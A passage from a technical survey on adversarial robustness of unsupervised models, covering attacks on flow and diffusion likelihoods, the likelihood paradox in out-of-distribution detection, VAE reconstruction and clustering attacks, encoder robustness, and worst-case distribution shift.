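Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 flow much more stable, but its NLL on clean images is 1.3 bits per dimension higher than the ordinary model's. The whole difference is extra regret, about 4,000 bits per image. Pope and colleagues' analysis of Gaussian models also predicts such a trade-off. A model trained only on perturbed images learns their distribution. Indeed, when Pope and colleagues generated samples from the adversarially trained flow and scored them with the ordinary one, the samples behaved like adversarial examples.

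Hybrid training reduces the extra regret to 0.2 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on LSUN. At ε = 2 and above, the hybrid models are about as robust as the adversarially trained ones. According to Pope and colleagues, the equivalent mixture is known to fail for classifiers.

A density model has an advantage here because it can assign high density to both clean and perturbed pictures. Let a(x) be a good density for clean pictures and b(x) a good density for perturbed ones. The average ½a(x) + ½b(x) is also a valid density, and its NLL on a clean picture is at most 1 bit higher than that of a(x) alone. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 1 bit is 0.0003 bits per dimension, so the observed increase of 0.2 must come largely from the limits of the flow or its training. This calculation doesn't account for the attack adapting to the model, which keeps changing the perturbed pictures during training.

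The defended models were tested against the same kind of attack used in their training, with more steps, so a stronger attack might do more damage. The published tables also cover only attacks that lower likelihood, and a model that has learned to accept perturbed pictures might be easier to fool with anomalies.

### Making noise look typical

Pope and colleagues ran the opposite attack on the ordinary GLOW models, using 100 steps to raise the likelihood of random noise images. With ε = 8, the noise reached scores close to those of real photographs. One noise image got 4.2 bits per dimension, compared with an average of 3.4 for CIFAR-10 test images. This is a semantic failure because people would see the same static before and after the attack. A lenient threshold would accept the noise image.

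The score of 4.2 on GLOW is close to the lowest that such an attack could reach against any normalised model. There are 2⁸ᴰ images with D coordinates and 256 brightness levels per coordinate. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2ᵇᴰ of these images can have an NLL of b bits per dimension or less. Each low-NLL image has at most 17ᴰ images, or about 2 to the power 4.09D, within eight brightness levels in every coordinate. If b is below 8 − 4.09 = 3.91, these neighbourhoods together cover only a tiny fraction of image space, so a random image almost never falls in one.

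### Attacks on a diffusion model's density

Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, attacked a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and came to a more favourable conclusion. They used the deterministic equation that turns a diffusion model into a flow. It moves a picture x₀ from time 0 to time 1 with velocity

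v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

where f and g are the drift and noise rate of the forward process and s is the learned score. At time 1 the picture has become a vector x₁ that should look like normal noise. Its log-density is

log q(x₀) = log n(x₁) + ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt

The divergence, div v, is the rate at which the flow spreads neighbouring points apart. This spreading lowers the density along the path, so the formula adds the decrease back.

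The exact divergence is a sum of 3,072 derivatives, each calculated separately. Arvinte and colleagues replaced it with a standard random estimate, zᵀ(∂v/∂x)z, where the entries of z are 1 or −1. They computed gradients by solving the equation in 21 steps with a fixed z. They measured the results with 1,001 steps and a new z at each step, so that an attack could not succeed merely by exploiting errors in the 21-step solver.

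Their attacks test whether a picture can have both high likelihood and high complexity. The complexity measure is the picture's size as a lossless PNG file, divided by the number of coordinates. Random noise scores slightly above 1 byte per coordinate because it doesn't compress, while a single-colour picture scores about 0.02. All six attacks try to raise the likelihood. The table gives the outcome for one example, with the log-density divided by the number of coordinates. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.06 is about eight brightness steps.

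| Attack | Where it searches | Log-density | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original test picture | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | Within 0.06 of a test picture | 3.49 | 0.783 |
| High-complexity | Same, with a reward for fine detail | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Random-region | Within 0.16 of a noise image | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior-only | Same, using only log n(x₁) | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Unrestricted | Anywhere in the pixel range | 3.72 | 0.603 |
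| Reverse integration | Within 0.16 of the vector x₁ | 6.69 | 0.400 |

In reverse integration, the attacker changes x₁ and runs the equation backwards to get a picture. Limiting the change to x₁ keeps log n(x₁) high, but the picture can change a great deal. The resulting pictures were smooth and nearly monochrome, and a few had recognisable content. In one case a vehicle became the silhouette of a cat.

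Across 20 samples, no attack produced an image with both high likelihood and high complexity. The near-sample attack raised the likelihood by smoothing the image. When the attack objective rewarded fine detail, the likelihood of most samples did not rise. Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the density estimate is robust against attacks designed to achieve both high likelihood and high complexity.

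The sample is small because the attacks require so much computation. One attack step took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory, so 500 steps take almost five hours. If an attack fails on all of 20 randomly chosen inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Some attacks may also have failed because of poor optimisation. The random-region attack, which is the closest to the noise attack on GLOW, was the least stable and sometimes diverged. Arvinte and colleagues regard this as a sign of gradient masking, where following the gradients doesn't lead to better perturbations even though they may exist.

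Their notion of robustness is also narrower than any of the four notions of vulnerability. In the example, the near-sample attack raised the log-density by 1.16 per coordinate, or about 3,600 nats in total, so the raw sensitivity is large. Single-colour pictures scored between 4.6 and 7.6 without any attack, far above the photograph's 2.33, so a detector that flags only low densities would accept them all.

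Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Estimation of Topological Dimension with Harmonic Score Maps*, tested the other direction. They define a "log-likelihood adversary" as a small perturbation that causes a large change in the model's log-likelihood without a matching change under the true distribution. This is close to excess sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, 20 PGD steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 raised their diffusion model's NLL from 3.29 to 5.28 bits per dimension. Random noise with the same budget raised it to 4.83, only 0.45 bits per dimension less than the attack.

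Yeats and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are inherently more robust than flows. Their budget differs from that of Pope and colleagues, but the two can be compared. Changing every coordinate by one brightness step has an ℓ2 length of 0.22 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 0.43 if they run from −1 to 1. Both are well within the ℓ2 budget of 0.8, yet a one-step brightness change was enough to bring GLOW to 6.3. The results therefore support the suggestion, provided that 20 steps of PGD came close to the worst case.

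The defence penalises scores that change quickly with the input. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the score changes at a rate of 1/σ², so the penalty makes the model overestimate the variance in the directions where it is smallest. The strongest penalty lowered the NLL under attack by 0.10 bits per dimension but raised it on clean images by 0.18.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar pictures

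Likelihood scores can also fail badly without an attack. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small GLOW model on CIFAR-10 and scored house-number photographs from SVHN. The house numbers got 2.39 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images, so the model assigned them a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. A GLOW model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, gave 1.83 to MNIST digits and 2.96 to its own test set. The same pattern appeared with an autoregressive model and a VAE. A model trained on SVHN, however, does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five GLOW models made almost no difference.

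Nalisnick and colleagues explain part of this by the variance of the data. Let r be the distribution of unfamiliar data, p that of the training data, and H the matrix of second derivatives of log q at their common mean. Then

E_r[log q(x)] − E_p[log q(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_r − Σ_p) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix. If log q curves downwards and the unfamiliar data vary less, both factors are negative and the difference is positive. The two datasets have similar means, but the pixel variance of SVHN is 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the values of the trained parameters. The expansion is crude, but it correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood.

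An exact model can behave the same way. If the model is the true density of the 100-dimensional standard normal distribution from the earlier example, data with the same mean and half the variance have an average log-density of −116.9, compared with −141.9 for the real data.

Another account emphasises complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the complexity of an input has too much influence on its likelihood. One of their experiments starts from random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels, then enlarges the result to the original size. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, the likelihood tends to rise as the image gets simpler. Serrà and colleagues correct for this with the score

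S(x) = NLL(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size of the image and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score suggests an anomaly. The score is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the trained model with a general-purpose compressor, so a plain image no longer benefits from being easy to predict. The same bias affects diffusion models, and *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) proposes a similar correction for them.

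According to the typical-set account, ordinary data need not lie where the density is highest, as in the 100-dimensional example. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues therefore proposed the typicality test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and they reported that it worked in several of the difficult cases.

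Researchers disagree about how much of the paradox is model error. The variance and typical-set accounts apply even to an exact model. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the paradox to estimation error. It also cites researchers who argue that likelihoods mostly reflect low-level features shared by many image datasets. The dispute matters for excess sensitivity. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures contains almost no close-ups of house numbers, then a model that gives them 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of its own test pictures is badly wrong about them, regardless of the geometry of typical sets.

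Bomatter and colleagues compared the remedies on a modern flow. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the detector nearly always scores the ordinary input as more anomalous.

| Trained on | Anomalies from | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Noise-space test |
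|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction works well for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but for the CelebA model it does worse than raw likelihood. The typicality test works poorly when ordinary data have a wide range of likelihoods. CIFAR-10 includes pictures with plain backgrounds and very high likelihoods, and the test flags these before any picture of a house number.

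The last column shows the method that Bomatter and colleagues propose, which runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise and checks whether the 3,072 resulting values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic measures departures from normality, and another detects correlations between neighbouring values. The method uses whichever result is more extreme compared with ordinary images. Its known weakness is large areas of constant background, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise even in ordinary images.

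The paradox may be much less of a problem outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the paradox seldom appears in tabular data.

### Consequences for anomaly detection

Flows are still widely used for anomaly detection, as *Multi-Flow* (2025) notes for industrial inspection. An attacker who wants to hide an anomaly from a likelihood threshold may not need gradients. Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on standard image corruptions. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.19 for altered contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, so the model usually assigned these corrupted images a higher likelihood than unaltered ones. Added noise had the opposite effect, with an AUROC of 1.00.

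The corrections block these simple tricks better than they would block a determined attacker. PGD changes the NLL gradually, so an attacker facing a typicality test could stop once the score enters the accepted band. The complexity correction can even help an attacker. The noise image that scored 4.2 under GLOW would still be about as hard to compress as other noise, at roughly 8.2 bits per dimension, so its corrected score would be −4.0. An ordinary picture with an NLL of 3.4 and a complexity of 6.4 bits per dimension, the value for the photograph used by Arvinte and colleagues, would score −3.0, so the noise would look more normal than the picture. These numbers come from different experiments, so the comparison is only approximate.

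Arvinte and colleagues suggest that subtracting complexity would make the diffusion model's density safe for adversarially robust detection. Their high-complexity attack comes close to testing this, since it optimizes for high likelihood and large file size at once. But their near-sample attack raised the example's log-density by 1.67 bits per coordinate while lowering its complexity by only 0.15, so the correction would cancel less than a tenth of the gain. This is harmless when the attack starts from an ordinary picture. To judge a detector, we would need to know whether the same attack works as well on an anomaly.

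The noise-space test might be harder to fool because it checks two statistics instead of one. However, Bomatter and colleagues evaluated it on dataset comparisons and corruptions, which are not chosen to fool the detector as an adversary's inputs would be. An attacker with full access could run gradient descent on both statistics.

Detectors that do not use likelihoods have faced stronger attacks and performed poorly. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports tests in which each detector treats one class of a dataset as ordinary and the rest as anomalies. Under a strong two-way attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of seven ordinary detectors fell to between 0.007 and 0.166. Three detectors designed for robustness reached 0.02 to 0.30, still worse than chance, though they did better on MNIST, at 0.29 to 0.77. These results show that a two-way attack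 can reverse a detector's ranking almost completely, but the figures do not carry over directly to density models, because most of these detectors measure distances between learned features. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same two-way attack against detectors built on a large pretrained vision model.

Likelihood is also used to defend other systems. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects a classifier that detects intrusions into energy networks from people who try to copy it by sending it large numbers of synthetic queries. A flow scores each query, and the system flags those whose likelihood falls below the range of legitimate ones. FlowGuard's developers used validation data to decide whether to flag low or high scores because, as the paradox shows, unfamiliar data can score too high as well as too low. An attacker who knew about the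 filter could alter queries to raise their likelihood under the flow before sending them, much as Pope and colleagues did with noise images.

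## Attacks on encodings, reconstructions and clusters

Many unsupervised models return something other than a score. An autoencoder returns a code and a reconstruction, a clustering algorithm returns groups, and a pretrained encoder returns a feature vector for other software to use. An attacker can target any of these outputs, and some of them have a much clearer correct answer than a density does.

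### Making an autoencoder reconstruct the wrong picture

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how someone could profit from such an attack. Two people share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker with a copy of the VAE offers the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten. The sender sees a kitten, but the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

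The attacker has an original picture x and a target picture x_t. Write enc(x) for the encoder's normal distribution over codes, m(x) for its mean and g for the decoder. An output attack compares reconstructions, while a latent attack compares codes:

output attack: minimise over δ: distance( g(m(x + δ)), g(m(x_t)) ) + C‖δ‖

latent attack: minimise over δ: KL( enc(x + δ) ‖ enc(x_t) ) + C‖δ‖

The constant C sets the penalty for a larger perturbation. The latent attack works because the decoder receives only the code, so inputs with matching codes get matching reconstructions.

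In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried both attacks on MNIST and SVHN. The output attack only blurred the reconstruction. The latent attack could reach the target, but perturbations as small as those that defeat classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. For 25 pairs of pictures, they varied C over 100 values and found that distortion increased almost linearly as the attack got closer to its target. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders.

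Tabacof and colleagues had expected a sudden jump like the one they saw in a classifier's class probabilities. When they plotted the raw scores that the classifier's last layer turns into probabilities, the jump disappeared and the trade-off was again nearly linear. Part of the apparent robustness of autoencoders therefore comes from the scale on which the output is measured. A classifier's answer flips when one score overtakes another, whereas a reconstruction has no such threshold.

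Kos and colleagues had more success, using VAEs and a variant trained with a GAN's discriminator. On MNIST, the output attack worked as well as the latent one. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, the target digit, compared with about 5 for the output attack. The output attack did slightly better on celebrity faces, but it is slower, taking 895 seconds per thousand SVHN pictures compared with 242, because it runs the decoder at every step.

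These perturbations were fairly large. For the latent attack, the root-mean-square change was 0.105 on MNIST and 0.051 on SVHN. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 27 and 13 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, compared with the usual limit of 8 for CIFAR-10 classifiers. In a sample of twelve SVHN attacks, eleven reconstructions showed the target digit, zero, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. Size alone does not explain the effect, though, because random noise of the same magnitude hardly changed the reconstructions on MNIST.

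Kos and colleagues also attacked a classifier that they had trained on the codes. On MNIST, the attack always made the classifier output the wrong class they had targeted, but many of the decoder's reconstructions did not show the target digit.

### What sets the margin of a VAE

A classifier's margin at x is the largest radius within which its predicted class stays the same. This definition is useless for a VAE, whose reconstruction changes with every perturbation and also varies at random, because the model samples its code. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore allow a tolerance r. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation δ if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within r of the one it gives for the unperturbed mean code:

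P( ‖g(m(x + δ) + s·η) − g(m(x))‖ ≤ r ) > 1/2

Here s is the encoder's standard deviation at x, coordinate by coordinate, and η is standard normal noise. The margin R(x) is the length below which every perturbation meets this condition. Camuto and colleagues prove that, to first order,

R(x) ≥ s_min · Φ⁻¹(p₀) / ‖J‖

The smallest entry of s is s_min, and p₀ is the probability that the encoder's noise alone keeps the reconstruction within r. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p₀ is 97.7%, then Φ⁻¹(p₀) is 2, so an attacker has to move the code by at least two standard deviations before the probability can fall to 50%. J is the matrix of derivatives of m, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by ‖J‖ converts the shift in the code into a change in the input.

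The decoder's steepness affects p₀ because a steep decoder magnifies the noise. One example is a VAE with a one-dimensional input and code, an encoder that multiplies its input by 0.5, and a tolerance of 1.

| Encoder noise s | Decoder multiplies by | p₀ | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | over 99.9999% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 68% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 95% | 1.69 |

With the decoder fixed, more noise halves the margin. Noise helps only if it makes training produce a flatter decoder, as in the last row, but that decoder reconstructs every input at half its value.

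This may reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST with constants of up to 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation, and the margins grew. Their decoders could adapt to the noise during training. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) fixed the steepness of the encoder and decoder in advance and found that the standard deviation then mattered little.

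One defence is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training objective by a constant β. Camuto and colleagues show that a larger β increases the encoder's variance and reduces ‖J‖. On MNIST, margins grew as β rose from 0.1 to 10. But too large a β ruins the reconstructions, and the model then fails the condition even without an attack. Penalising ‖J‖ directly made the VAE worse at generation.

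*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) instead penalises total correlation, a measure of how strongly the coordinates of the code depend on one another. This too improves robustness but lowers sample quality. The paper's Seatbelt-VAE is meant to lessen this trade-off by using several layers of codes and applying a penalty to the top layer. A simpler multi-layer version had failed to gain the same robustness.

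None of these defences guarantees a margin before training, so Barrett and colleagues constrain the networks themselves. Their encoder mean can stretch distances by at most a factor b and their decoder by at most a. With fixed encoder noise s, two reconstructions sampled with and without the perturbation are more likely than not to lie within r of each other whenever ‖δ‖ is below

√( ½(r/a)² − 4‖s‖² ) / b

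On MNIST, Barrett and colleagues used r = 8. With a = b = 5 and ‖s‖ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.22. Raising ‖s‖ to 0.25 lowers the margin only to 0.20, whereas raising a and b to 10 lowers it to 0.05. These guarantees are weak, because a tolerance of 8 permits a change of 29% of the brightness range in every pixel, and the latent attacks of Kos and colleagues on MNIST had an average length of 2.96, more than 13 times the guaranteed 0.22. The margins that Barrett and colleagues measured with actual attacks were larger than the guarantees and, on average, larger than those of an ordinary VAE. Limits between about 5 and 10 were useful, since tighter ones damaged reconstructions too much and looser ones left the VAE about as fragile as before.

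### Joining two clusters with one point

An attacker can manipulate clustering by changing the data set, since every point helps determine the groups. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018), a preprint of work that Battista Biggio and colleagues first published in 2013, provides a framework for simulating such attacks. Rios Insua and colleagues divide the attacks in this framework into poisoning, which adds points that change how the algorithm groups the others, and obfuscation, which slightly alters a point so that it lands in a chosen cluster.

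Single-linkage clustering is especially fragile. It starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where the distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and merging stops when no two clusters are within 2.5 of each other. This gives two clusters, {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7, 8}, separated by a gap of 4. If an attacker adds a point at 4, it lies 2 from each cluster, so all seven points merge into one cluster.

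An algorithm that measured distances between cluster averages would resist this attack. The averages are 1 and 7, so the new point is 3 from both and stays alone. Bridges can also split clusters, because if single linkage has to return a fixed number of clusters, joining two of them forces it to split another.

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) turns the idea into an algorithm for attacking malware clustering. If the data form k clusters, the attacker considers the k − 1 shortest links between them and takes a candidate point from each. The most thorough version adds each candidate in turn, reruns the clustering, and keeps the one that does the most damage. Faster versions avoid the reruns. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* reports experiments on real data in which an attacker could seriously damage single-linkage clustering while controlling only a very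 small fraction of the points. That paper does not test any defences.

### Measuring encoders without labels

Developers often build classifiers on top of a public encoder, which maps a picture to a vector of features. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the encoder but has no access to the classifier. The attacker can still fool the classifier by altering a picture of a cat until its features resemble those of a dog, which is a latent attack without a decoder.

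Feature vectors have no natural unit, so it is unclear how far one may move before this counts as a failure. Petrov and Kwiatkowska use other pictures as the yardstick. They assume that a picture should be more similar to its own perturbed version than to any other picture, and define two risks for a random pair x and x′:

- Breakaway risk is the probability that the perturbation moving x furthest in feature space leaves it closer to x′ than to the original x.
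- Overlap risk is the probability that x′, perturbed to resemble x, ends up closer to x than x does after a perturbation to resemble x′.

PGD approximates the worst perturbations, using distance in feature space instead of the classification loss. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also report nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of perturbed images whose closest clean image is still their original.

They tested six encoders trained without labels and one taken from a supervised classifier. For all seven, an attack with a budget of 0.05 per pixel and 50 PGD steps moved the typical picture's encoding further than the distance between the encodings of 99.9% of random pairs of pictures. No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM, for example, had the lowest overlap risk, at 34%, but the highest breakaway risk, at 0.41%.

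Petrov and Kwiatkowska then briefly fine-tuned one encoder, MOCOv2, with three kinds of label-free adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained on the features.

| Measure | Original MOCOv2 | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 67% | 57–60% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000–0.049% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 17–64% |
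| Overlap risk | 92% | 0% |
| Successful impersonations, 3 steps | 34% | 15–19% |
| Successful impersonations, 10 steps | 63% | 55–60% |
| Successful impersonations, 50 steps | 76% | 72–76% |

In a collection of 100,000 pictures, a breakaway risk of 0.254% means that about 250 others are closer to the attacked picture than the original is, so nearest-neighbour accuracy can be zero even when the breakaway risk is low.

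Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, as it usually does, and the label-free measures exaggerate the practical gain. Overlap risk fell from 92% to zero, but a 50-step attack still fooled the cat-and-dog classifier almost as often as before. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the images that fooled it after adversarial training had stronger visible distortions, which a person might notice, and that longer adversarial training might help more.

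### Perturbing the encoder of a latent diffusion model

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run the diffusion process on the codes of a VAE instead of on pixels. Most recent work on attacking the VAE's encoder is meant to protect pictures. The owner adds a faint perturbation to a picture before publishing it, so that anyone who tries to edit or imitate it with a diffusion model gets a poor result.

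*DIA* (2025) contrasts two early methods. PhotoGuard attacks the encoder, so the diffusion process starts from a corrupted code, while AdvDM attacks the network that removes noise. *AdLift* (2025), which protects three-dimensional scenes, attacks the encoder because the diffusion model has proved difficult to attack directly. Its untargeted version pushes the code away from the original's, and its targeted version pulls it towards the code of a chosen image, as Tabacof and colleagues did.

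Small perturbations move these codes a long way. *CAT* (2025) compared nine protective methods with random noise at a budget of 16/255, and all nine distorted the codes more than the noise did. *CAT* also retrains the encoder with a small add-on network to test how well the protection lasts. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training to Stable Diffusion's encoder, using ten PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. It leaves the decoder unchanged so that the encoder still works with the existing diffusion model.

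*VOID* (2026) attacks the encoder's variance, inflating it until the code is too noisy to use. The bound of Camuto and colleagues does not cover this attack because it assumes that a perturbation moves only the mean of the code. They justified the assumption by showing that attacks on small VAEs did most of their damage through the mean.

Its developers tested it against an attacker who fine-tunes the encoder, decoder and diffusion network together on the protected picture, which takes about 79 GB of memory. Unstable gradients stalled this training for over 70 steps. Adding a KL penalty to bring the variance back to normal made it converge faster, but the edited pictures were still severely blurred. An attacker with a different strategy might still do better.

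### Which attacks have a fixed correct output

Attacks on reconstructions closely resemble attacks on classifiers, because the correct output is known to within the perturbation budget. Given x + δ, an autoencoder should arguably return either x + δ itself or the original x, and these differ by no more than the budget. If it reconstructs an image of a kitten as a payment request, the output is wrong by either standard. Impersonation resembles a classifier attack even more closely, because the altered image of a cat still shows a cat and the attack succeeds only if the final classifier gets it wrong.

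The codes themselves have no correct value. If every code were multiplied by ten and the decoder divided by ten first, all reconstructions would stay the same, but distances between codes would grow tenfold. This rescaling does not change the risks defined by Petrov and Kwiatkowska, because they only compare distances with one another. Uneven rescaling can still change them, much as a change of coordinates can change anomaly rankings. A large shift in the code is therefore evidence of failure only if it harms a reconstruction, an edit or a later decision.

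Whether a changed clustering is wrong depends on whether the groups exist independently of the algorithm. Malware families do, so if an inserted program causes two families to be merged, an analyst could verify the error. In the one-dimensional example, nobody can say that two clusters is the right answer for the seven points, because a genuine measurement at 4 would be a reason to doubt the gap.

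An attacker may also alter a code directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes attacks that search for a small change to a code that ruins the decoder's output or makes a batch of generated samples look alike. There is no original picture to preserve, and a different code should produce a somewhat different picture, so a robust decoder's output should change by the right amount, as with densities.

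## How a worst-case distribution shift is defined without labels

The attacks described so far change one input at a time, whereas a distribution shift changes the data as a whole, as when a density estimator fitted to summer photographs is used to score winter ones. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can prepare a model for the worst shift within an ambiguity set, which is the set of distributions being considered. For a density estimator, the best model depends heavily on the choice of loss and ambiguity set.

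### Why the usual types of shift do not apply

In supervised learning, researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x). This could happen to a vehicle classifier, for example, if more of its photographs were taken at night. Label shift changes the class proportions, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), for example if there were more trucks on the road. Concept shift changes p(y|x), for example if a new rule counted pickups as cars.

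Covariate shift is comparatively harmless because it leaves p(y|x) unchanged. A classifier that outputs the correct p(y|x) at every input therefore remains optimal under any input distribution.

A density estimator has no label y to predict. Its target is p(x), the distribution that produces the inputs, so every shift in that distribution changes the target. The best model of a distribution is the distribution itself, so no model can be optimal for two different distributions. Suppose the engineer from the first section has an exact model, N(0, 1), of her thermometer's errors. If the thermometer drifts and its errors now follow N(1, 1), her model has a regret of 0.5 nats.

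Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, sort shifts of a whole distribution by their cause instead. The data may come from a new region or season, or an analyst may want adverse but plausible scenarios for a stress test. New context, a new measurement or the collective behaviour of many interacting agents may also change what is probable. This list helps in choosing a plausible ambiguity set, but it does not show which part of the distribution stays fixed. A modeller can assume a fixed part, for instance by letting only the topic proportions in a collection of texts change.

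Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that DRO guards against a shift that happens after someone has chosen the model, whereas classical robust statistics tries to undo errors that entered the data beforehand.

### Three objectives

Let 𝒫 be the ambiguity set and q the model. Three quantities are candidates for the worst case:

worst log loss: minimise over q: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[−log q(x)]

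worst regret: minimise over q: max over P in 𝒫 of KL(P‖q)

moving-target error: minimise over q: max over P in 𝒫 of D(P, q)

Log loss penalises the model for the unpredictability of the data as well as its own errors. To remove the first part, regret subtracts the entropy of P from the log loss, much as excess sensitivity subtracts the change in the true density.

In the moving-target error, D can be any measure of difference between the model and the shifted distribution. Regret is the case where D is the KL divergence. Other choices of D work for GANs, which have no usable density, and some stay finite where the KL divergence is infinite. For a diffusion model, D can compare the learned score with the score of the shifted data.

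A coin example shows how log loss and regret differ. Suppose the coin is either fair or always lands heads, so the possible distributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). The table gives the results in bits for two models.

| Model | Log loss, fair coin | Log loss, always heads | Regret, fair coin | Regret, always heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

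The model (0.5, 0.5) minimises worst-case log loss, because any other model loses more than 1 bit on the fair coin. It still loses 1 bit if the coin always lands heads, when a perfect model would lose nothing.

Let a be the model's probability of heads. The regret is −log₂ a if the coin always lands heads, and −½ log₂(a(1 − a)) − 1 if it is fair. As a rises, the regret on the always-heads coin falls, but above a = 0.5 the regret on the fair coin rises. The worst regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal. That requires (1 − a)/a = 1/4, which gives a = 0.8 and a regret of 0.322 bits on either coin.

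### Worst log loss and maximum entropy

As in the coin example, the member of the set with the highest entropy in general minimises the worst log loss. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) cites Topsøe's 1979 work, among others, for this result and generalises it to other loss functions.

To prove this, let P\* be the member with the highest entropy, and suppose that P\*, used as a model, had a log loss above H(P\*) on some other member P. Mixing a little of P into P\* would then raise its entropy, which is impossible because P\* has the highest entropy in the set. The log loss of P\* is therefore at most H(P\*) on every member. No other model can have a lower worst case, because every model has a log loss of at least H(P\*) on data from P\*.

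The argument requires the set to be convex, meaning that mixtures of its members are also members. It also requires the highest entropy to be finite and attained by some member. With finitely many outcomes, any closed convex set meets these conditions. If the set is not convex, one can first add all the mixtures. This does not change the worst-case log loss, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts. For a coin that lands either always heads or always tails, the highest-entropy distribution is then a fair coin, which was not in the original set.

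The theorem gives a reason to fit normal distributions. Suppose the engineer knows only that her thermometer's errors have mean 0 and variance 1. Among all such distributions, N(0, 1) has the highest entropy, and its log loss is 1.42 nats whichever one the errors follow. But its regret can be infinite. Errors of exactly 1 or −1, each with probability one half, also have mean 0 and variance 1. On these errors, any density model does infinitely worse than a model that assigns each value its true probability.

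### Worst regret and channel capacity

The smallest achievable worst regret equals the capacity of a communication channel. Imagine that someone picks a member P_θ of the set at random, with weights w, and the channel outputs one data point X drawn from it. Capacity is the largest mutual information I(Θ; X), between the choice of member Θ and the data point, that any weights can give:

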